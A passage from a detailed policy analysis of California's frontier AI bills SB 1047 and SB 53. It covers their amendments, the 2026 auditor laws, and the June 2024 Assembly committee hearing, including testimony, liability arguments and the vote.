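He acted on all of these by the end of August, starting with whistleblower protection. The existing bill let employees tell the Attorney General about violations of the developer's safety duties. The July 3 version also let them go to the Labor Commissioner, and let them report any AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the bill to cover and their employer had broken no law. The wider scope matters because employees may notice a danger that lawmakers did not foresee.

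The July 3 text also replaced the auditor's certificate with a yearly audit, still starting in 2028. A developer could release a model and have it audited months later, so auditors could no longer delay a launch. They would write a report listing any violations and recommending improvements. The Division would no longer accredit auditors and would only issue guidance on how to conduct audits.

Calvin attributed the removal of the Division in August to concerns about "excessive institutional overhead". The Government Operations Agency took over the thresholds, safety guidance and binding rules for auditors. It had until January 1, 2027 to write the auditor rules, a year after the first audits were due under the new text. Compliance statements and incident reports went to the Attorney General, and the statements were no longer made under penalty of perjury. Developers now had to publish their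 safety protocols and audit reports, with sensitive passages removed. "Reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, replaced "reasonable assurance".

The biggest concession was on penalties. On June 5 Wiener had based the maximum fine on the cost of the computing power used in training, although the staff's summary still gave the older formula based on development cost. A first violation involving a model trained with $100 million of computing power could have brought a fine of up to $10 million. The August amendments limited that fine to violations that caused harm or created an imminent threat. Otherwise, a company that ignored its protocol could still face a court order, but not that fine. This weakened a bill meant to make companies take precautions before anything went wrong.

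CalCompute changed least in substance. A 14-member consortium would plan it and try to place it within the University of California, but only if the Legislature provided money.

### The duties in SB 53

| | Committee amendments, June 2024 | Final SB 1047, August 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned | Banned, along with most internal use | No general ban |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Required | Not required |
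| Safety plan | Sent to the state | Published, with redactions | Published by large developers, with redactions |
| Outside audits | Certificate before release, from 2028 | Yearly, from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10 percent of computing cost | The same, but only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million |

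The safety plan that SB 53 requires must explain how a large developer identifies dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased weights. A company that promises not to release models above a certain level of risk must keep that promise, but the law does not require it to make one. The Legislature acknowledged, in findings that PolicyRisk reproduces, that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care".

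The law replaces critical harm with "catastrophic risk" and gives a number for casualties. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, so an attack by an autonomous robot that seriously injured 51 people could qualify. The exception for public information now applies only if the information is available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The change addresses both the scattered virology papers and information from smaller general-purpose models.

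Incident reporting requirements became much narrower. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, the theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, and by then a warning is much less useful. However, anyone can report incidents to the state, as the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) emphasized when he signed the law. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

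Whistleblower protection also became narrower. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but not contractors. According to a September 2025 analysis by Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee staff, the Legislature removed the protection for contractors and a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to satisfy the bill's opponents. The plan for CalCompute remained almost unchanged.

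### Auditors and outside verification in 2026

California has since passed two laws about AI auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire one. Newsom signed both on September 9, 2026. Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee at the 2024 hearing, wrote one of them, AB 1405. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not offer or conduct the audits the law covers. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), would have made them wait a year after the audit before accepting a job with that company.

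The other law is SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney. The privacy committee passed it 11–2 that July, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2026). By January 1, 2028, the agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These organizations may charge the companies they assess, but their pay may not depend on the result. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require any company to use one or undergo an audit. An audit can be evidence in a lawsuit over harm from AI, but it does not decide the case. A 2025 version of the bill would have gone further by giving developers of certified models a presumption against liability.

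OpenAI and Anthropic supported both laws, according to MLex (2026). BSA, a software trade group, objected that AI standards were still developing and that California was moving too fast. The lack of established standards is a good reason to be careful about requiring audits, but a weaker reason not to regulate auditors.

An Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The California committee had chosen the same starting date for SB 1047's audits in 2024. But the Illinois audits check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). SB 1047's auditors would also have checked whether companies met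 duties set by the state, including the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

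## The testimony, the members' reasons and the vote

Sneha Revanur, the 19-year-old leader of Encode Justice, and Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action testified for SB 1047. Kagan had also founded a startup that used AI to build donation software for nonprofits. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce testified against the bill, as did a scientist from a small San Diego company that forecasts the weather for farmers, wineries and other landowners. CalMatters lists the scientist only as an unidentified speaker. Wiener had also brought Chris Painter, policy director of METR, to answer technical questions. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. Painter told the members that METR takes no position on legislation.

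### The registered positions

Most of the registered supporters were small organizations. The committee's list included AI safety groups such as Redwood Research, startups such as Elicit, several venture capital firms and the state council of the Service Employees International Union. The opponents were mainly trade associations. Some, such as TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, represented technology companies, while others represented industries far from technology, such as land titles and traffic barricades.

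Four organizations wanted changes. The software trade group BSA and California Life Sciences opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it, and California Life Sciences wanted an exemption for its industry. Oakland Privacy and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took the position "support if amended". The foundation's representative gave that position in the middle of a line of opponents, and Bauer-Kahan joked that it had thrown her off.

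None of the large AI laboratories appeared on any of the lists, although several opposed the bill by the end of the summer. Their absence weakened the hearing as a source of evidence, because the members heard from no company that expected to train a covered model. The one business owner or employee who testified against the bill said it would not cover his company's model. Painter came closest to describing from experience what compliance would involve.

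### Acting before a disaster

Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat, asked Wiener about the objection that the bill was premature because nobody yet knew the risks, and what harm there would be in waiting. Wiener answered that legislators had waited on data privacy and social media and acted only after the damage was done. Kagan had already told the committee that California should not wait for an "AI Chernobyl".

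Wiener's comparison is good evidence that legislatures respond slowly to technology, but weaker evidence that AI would cause a catastrophe. People could observe the harms of social media while lawmakers hesitated, whereas Kagan himself said that current AI models did not pose the risks the bill addressed, though the next generation might.

Wiener told the committee that, as far as anyone knew, no existing model was large enough for the bill to cover. Eight months later, xAI released one that was, by Epoch AI's estimate.

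The weather scientist proposed that the law instead punish harmful uses of AI and not regulate its development. Bauer-Kahan replied that laws usually address harm after it happens, but that legislators had a chance here to prevent it. Her answer is persuasive for mass-casualty attacks, since no later penalty can undo them and the attackers may be out of reach, but whether prevention is worthwhile still depends on its drawbacks.

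### What testing would cost

Irwin asked how long it took to test a model for catastrophic dangers. Painter estimated that testing the models then available took "single-digit weeks" and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to single-digit millions. For a model that cost $100 million to train, he said, testing would conservatively be a single-digit percentage of the training cost. A $500,000 test would add half a percent, and a $5 million test 5 percent.

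Painter gave the only estimate of compliance costs at the hearing. Daylami called the duties after training "unworkable" but offered no figure. Painter's estimate makes it hard to argue that testing itself was impossible or ruinously expensive for companies of this size.

Painter's figures covered only part of what the bill required. They were for the time it took to find early evidence that a model lacked a hazardous capability. If tests found one, the developer would have to show that its safeguards kept the risk reasonable, which could take much longer. The figures also left out security against skilled attackers, outside audits and legal advice. Painter cautioned that testing methods were still emerging and that costs would vary between companies.

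### Whether voluntary promises were enough

Wiener, Revanur and Kagan pointed out that the leading companies had already promised to do much of what the bill required. Google, Meta and OpenAI had made such commitments in Seoul a month earlier. Supporters cited the promises to show that safety evaluations were feasible, but argued that the state should not rely on promises alone. Wiener said nobody knew who would be running these companies in five years or what pressure they would face to make a profit. Kagan argued that a purely voluntary system would punish responsible companies, because they would fall behind less careful ones.

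Kagan's argument is the better case for a law, but it is hard to reconcile with Wiener's assurance that the bill would not impede innovation "in any way". If careful companies fall behind, being careful must take extra time or money, and a law would make every company it covered spend it. Supporters could reasonably say the delay was small and worth accepting, but they could not consistently say there would be none.

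The opponents at the hearing did not explain why companies could keep these promises voluntarily but not under a law. Perhaps it is because a company making a voluntary promise decides for itself what counts as an adequate test and an acceptable risk, while under SB 1047 a court could have overruled it. Wiener suspected that the companies' real objection was to liability.

### Mathematics, misuse and small companies

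The weather scientist told the members that some people called his work artificial intelligence, "but I call it math". He argued that the bill restricted linear algebra, a subject taught in high school, when the state could rely on existing laws against fraud, impersonation and cyberattacks. Wiener agreed that AI was linear algebra but said that companies were using it at a scale that would change the world. Describing AI as mathematics is a weak argument against regulating it, because governments regulate reactors, which are applied physics. The scientist shared the Chamber's view on the more serious question of whether the state should regulate a powerful tool or only its uses.

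He feared that his company would be liable if an arsonist used its forecasts, which help landowners prevent forest fires, to choose a day dry enough to start one. He conceded that the bill did not cover his model but said that he might one day spend $100 million on training a better one.

Under the amended text, his company would have had several defenses even then. A fire that a person sets is not a weapons attack, a cyberattack or a crime that a model commits autonomously, so it could count as a critical harm only under the catch-all for other harms of comparable severity. If the arsonist could have learned the same thing from a public forecast, the exception for publicly accessible information would apply. The ban on release also applied only if the risk was unreasonable. His example does show that the catch-all left a lot for courts to decide.

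He also argued that the costs would reach small companies, which adapt large models and would suffer if a developer had to withdraw one. Wiener replied that the bill was "not about regulating startups," but this did not address the argument, because a startup with no duties under the bill could still lose the model its product depends on. On Painter's figures, though, testing would add little to the price of a large model, and a ban on release would affect only models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

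Daylami also said that developers might have to shut down harmless products built on a covered model. The amended bill let developers describe in their own protocols when they would order a shutdown, so they had no reason to order one because of a harmless product. But if they did order a full shutdown, it was supposed to include all the derivatives they controlled, including harmless ones.

### Whether developers would leave California

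Daylami warned that companies would choose to develop AI in neighboring states without such rules. Wiener called this "a little bit of a red herring" because the bill, like California's privacy law, would apply to companies doing business in the state, wherever they trained their models.

The amended definition of a developer supports him, because it did not depend on where training took place. A company that moved its engineers to Nevada and kept selling to Californians would have gained little. Withholding a model from California was a more plausible way to avoid the bill, but the company would have lost one of its largest markets. Daylami's warning makes more sense as a prediction about the state's reputation among investors and founders, but she offered no evidence of how many would be deterred.

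### Congress and the European Union

CalChamber (2024) had argued in April that AI safety was a federal issue that the federal government was already addressing appropriately. At the June hearing, Wiener agreed that a uniform national law would be ideal and accepted that Congress could override California's, but he did not expect Congress to act. He said Congress had passed no significant technology legislation since the 1990s apart from the law to ban TikTok, and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise had said a week earlier that he saw nothing significant coming on AI.

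Daylami objected that the federal government was acting even if Congress was not. Bauer-Kahan asked her which federal measures were enforceable. Daylami named none and said the Chamber wanted to see what emerged before deciding whether the state needed to add to it. Wiener said nothing enforceable was coming from Washington. He complained that critics had told him to follow the federal government and then faulted him for borrowing from President Biden's executive order on AI.

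He slightly overstated the point. Biden's order required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their safety test results to the federal government. But it did not stop them from releasing a dangerous model, and a later president could cancel it, as Donald Trump did in January 2025. If California had followed the Chamber's advice, it would have had little to build on. States were still writing their own rules in July 2026, when Illinois enacted its audit requirement.

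Bauer-Kahan also found the opposition perplexing because companies selling in Europe would have to comply with the European Union's AI Act. She believed the Act went significantly further than SB 1047 and would require licenses for models this risky. Daylami said the Chamber had not had time to compare the two measures since the amendments, but she had heard SB 1047 went further in some respects.

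Both had a point. The European law covers far more uses of AI and, because of its lower computing threshold, more models. For the largest general-purpose models, however, it requires evaluation, risk reduction and incident reporting, but not a license. The amended California bill required a shutdown capability and an auditor's certificate before release, and these European rules require neither. A company that complied in Europe would have done much, but not all, of the work needed to comply in California.

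### What Wiener said about liability

Bauer-Kahan reminded the witnesses that liability was a matter for the Judiciary Committee, but it came up throughout the hearing. Wiener described the bill's provisions as very narrow. He said that only the Attorney General could sue, and only if a catastrophe had happened and the developer had not done the safety evaluation. He said a developer that had done the evaluation was "protected".

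He was right that the bill gave private citizens no new right to sue. He had also resisted calls for strict liability, under which a developer would have to pay for harm even if it had acted reasonably. The rest of his description does not match the text that the committee was voting on:

- **Catastrophe.** According to the staff's summary, the Attorney General could sue with reasonable cause to believe that a developer was violating the bill. Court orders were available in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so the state did not have to wait for a disaster. The staff mentioned no such limit on civil penalties, and Wiener added one only in August.
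- **Evaluation.** No clause protected a developer merely because it had tested its model. A company that tested a model, found an unreasonable risk and released it anyway would have broken the law. So would a company that tested thoroughly but failed to report the theft of a model that increased the risk of a critical harm.
- **Who could recover money.** People harmed by a violation could not sue under the bill, but the Attorney General could seek damages for them.

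Good testing would still have been useful evidence for a developer in court, though it would not have given the developer immunity. The bill required the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions that took into account how rigorous a developer's protocol was, how it compared with other companies' protocols, and whether the developer had followed it.

Wiener also argued that his bill was "dramatically narrower" than existing law, because anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue for negligence. He admitted that courts had not settled how such cases would turn out. Joe Patterson, the committee's Republican vice chair, asked whether the bill would stop other lawsuits. "No. No, it does not," Wiener said. The bill expressly preserved existing rights and duties, so it would add to the liability developers already faced.

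The bill might have made negligence suits easier to win, because California courts can treat the violation of a safety law as evidence of negligence. Revanur presented this link to negligence law as an advantage, telling the committee that the bill would "clarify the duty of care for developers".

The opponents overstated their case too. Daylami called developers' liability "exclusive", but nothing in the bill excused the person who misused a model. The Chamber also warned of criminal liability in its letter. The bill did require certifications under penalty of perjury, but perjury requires a knowingly false statement, so an honest mistake about a model's safety would not qualify.

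### The members' reasons

Four of the committee's 11 members spoke about the bill. Irwin asked the most questions and later voted for it. Drawing on her work in cybersecurity, she doubted that the Frontier Model Division could hire enough experts, and suggested giving it fewer tasks or relying more on federal standards. Wiener said that the state would have to pay competitive salaries and called the Division's duties "quite doable". Irwin's concern was timely because the committee's amendments were about to add to those duties.

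Josh Hoover, a Republican, wanted to know whether the bill struck the right balance between risks and benefits. He asked the opponents how to strike a better balance, and the weather scientist repeated that the state should regulate misuse. He then asked Wiener to respond to the opponents' concerns and explain his approach. Hoover did not say what he thought of either answer.

Patterson objected mainly to the timetable. The day before, he had seen people outside his office trying to work out what the amendments did, and he wanted to hear from more of those affected by what he called "a big rewrite". But he said the bill's aim wasn't "crazy", that something needed to happen and that he was not sure Congress would ever get around to it. Wiener replied that he had published an outline the previous September to invite comments, but that most had come in the past two months. This was a fair defense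 of his consultation, but it didn't address the short time people had to study that week's amendments.

Bauer-Kahan gave the fullest reasons for voting yes. She thought the amendments had made the bill clear and that it required only risk assessments from companies, which many of the Chamber's members already performed. She valued open models for the competition they brought, though she recognized their risks, and said the narrower shutdown rule should protect open models. She added that CalCompute might be one of the best things in the bill.

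She also said that nobody had told her they objected to the definition of critical harm, and took this as a sign of consensus. The lack of objections showed only that people thought mass-casualty attacks were bad, which was never in doubt, while the dispute was over how much a developer should have to do to prevent them. Wiener's favorite description of his bill was "light touch". Patterson had said that nobody else described it to him that way, and she partly agreed with him, preferring the word "reasonable".

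The other seven members gave no reasons at the hearing.

### The roll call

The first roll call was five in favor and none against. A California committee can pass a bill only with a majority of its full membership, six in this case, so Bauer-Kahan held the roll open for absent members. Three more members voted yes later that day. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the eight yes votes came from Bauer-Kahan, Isaac Bryan, Irwin, Josh Lowenthal, Liz Ortega, Chris Ward, Buffy Wicks and Lori Wilson, all Democrats. Patterson, Hoover and Diane Dixon did not vote. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) lists all three as Republicans.

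A bill needs a fixed number of yes votes to pass the committee, so not voting hurts its chances as much as voting no. But abstaining lets a member withhold support without going on record against the bill, which suited Patterson's statement that he was not necessarily opposed. The three Republicans were willing to vote no, and did so on another bill, SB 1272, the same day. The 8–0 vote therefore shows that no committee member formally opposed SB 1047, though not every member supported it.

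Patterson and Dixon considered the bill again on July 2 as members of the Judiciary Committee. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) lists nine votes in favor, one against and two members not voting. The committee had nine Democrats and three Republicans, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1287* (2024), a record of another vote that day. The Republicans were Patterson, Dixon and Kate Sanchez. The nine votes in favor probably came from the nine Democrats. If so, one Republican voted against the bill and the other two abstained, which means at least one of Patterson and Dixon abstained for a second time.

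Support for the bill among the privacy committee's Democrats had weakened by the end of the summer. The California Legislature's record of the August 28 Assembly floor vote lists 48 members in favor, including six of the eight who had passed the bill in committee in June. The other two, Irwin and Ortega, are not listed in favor.
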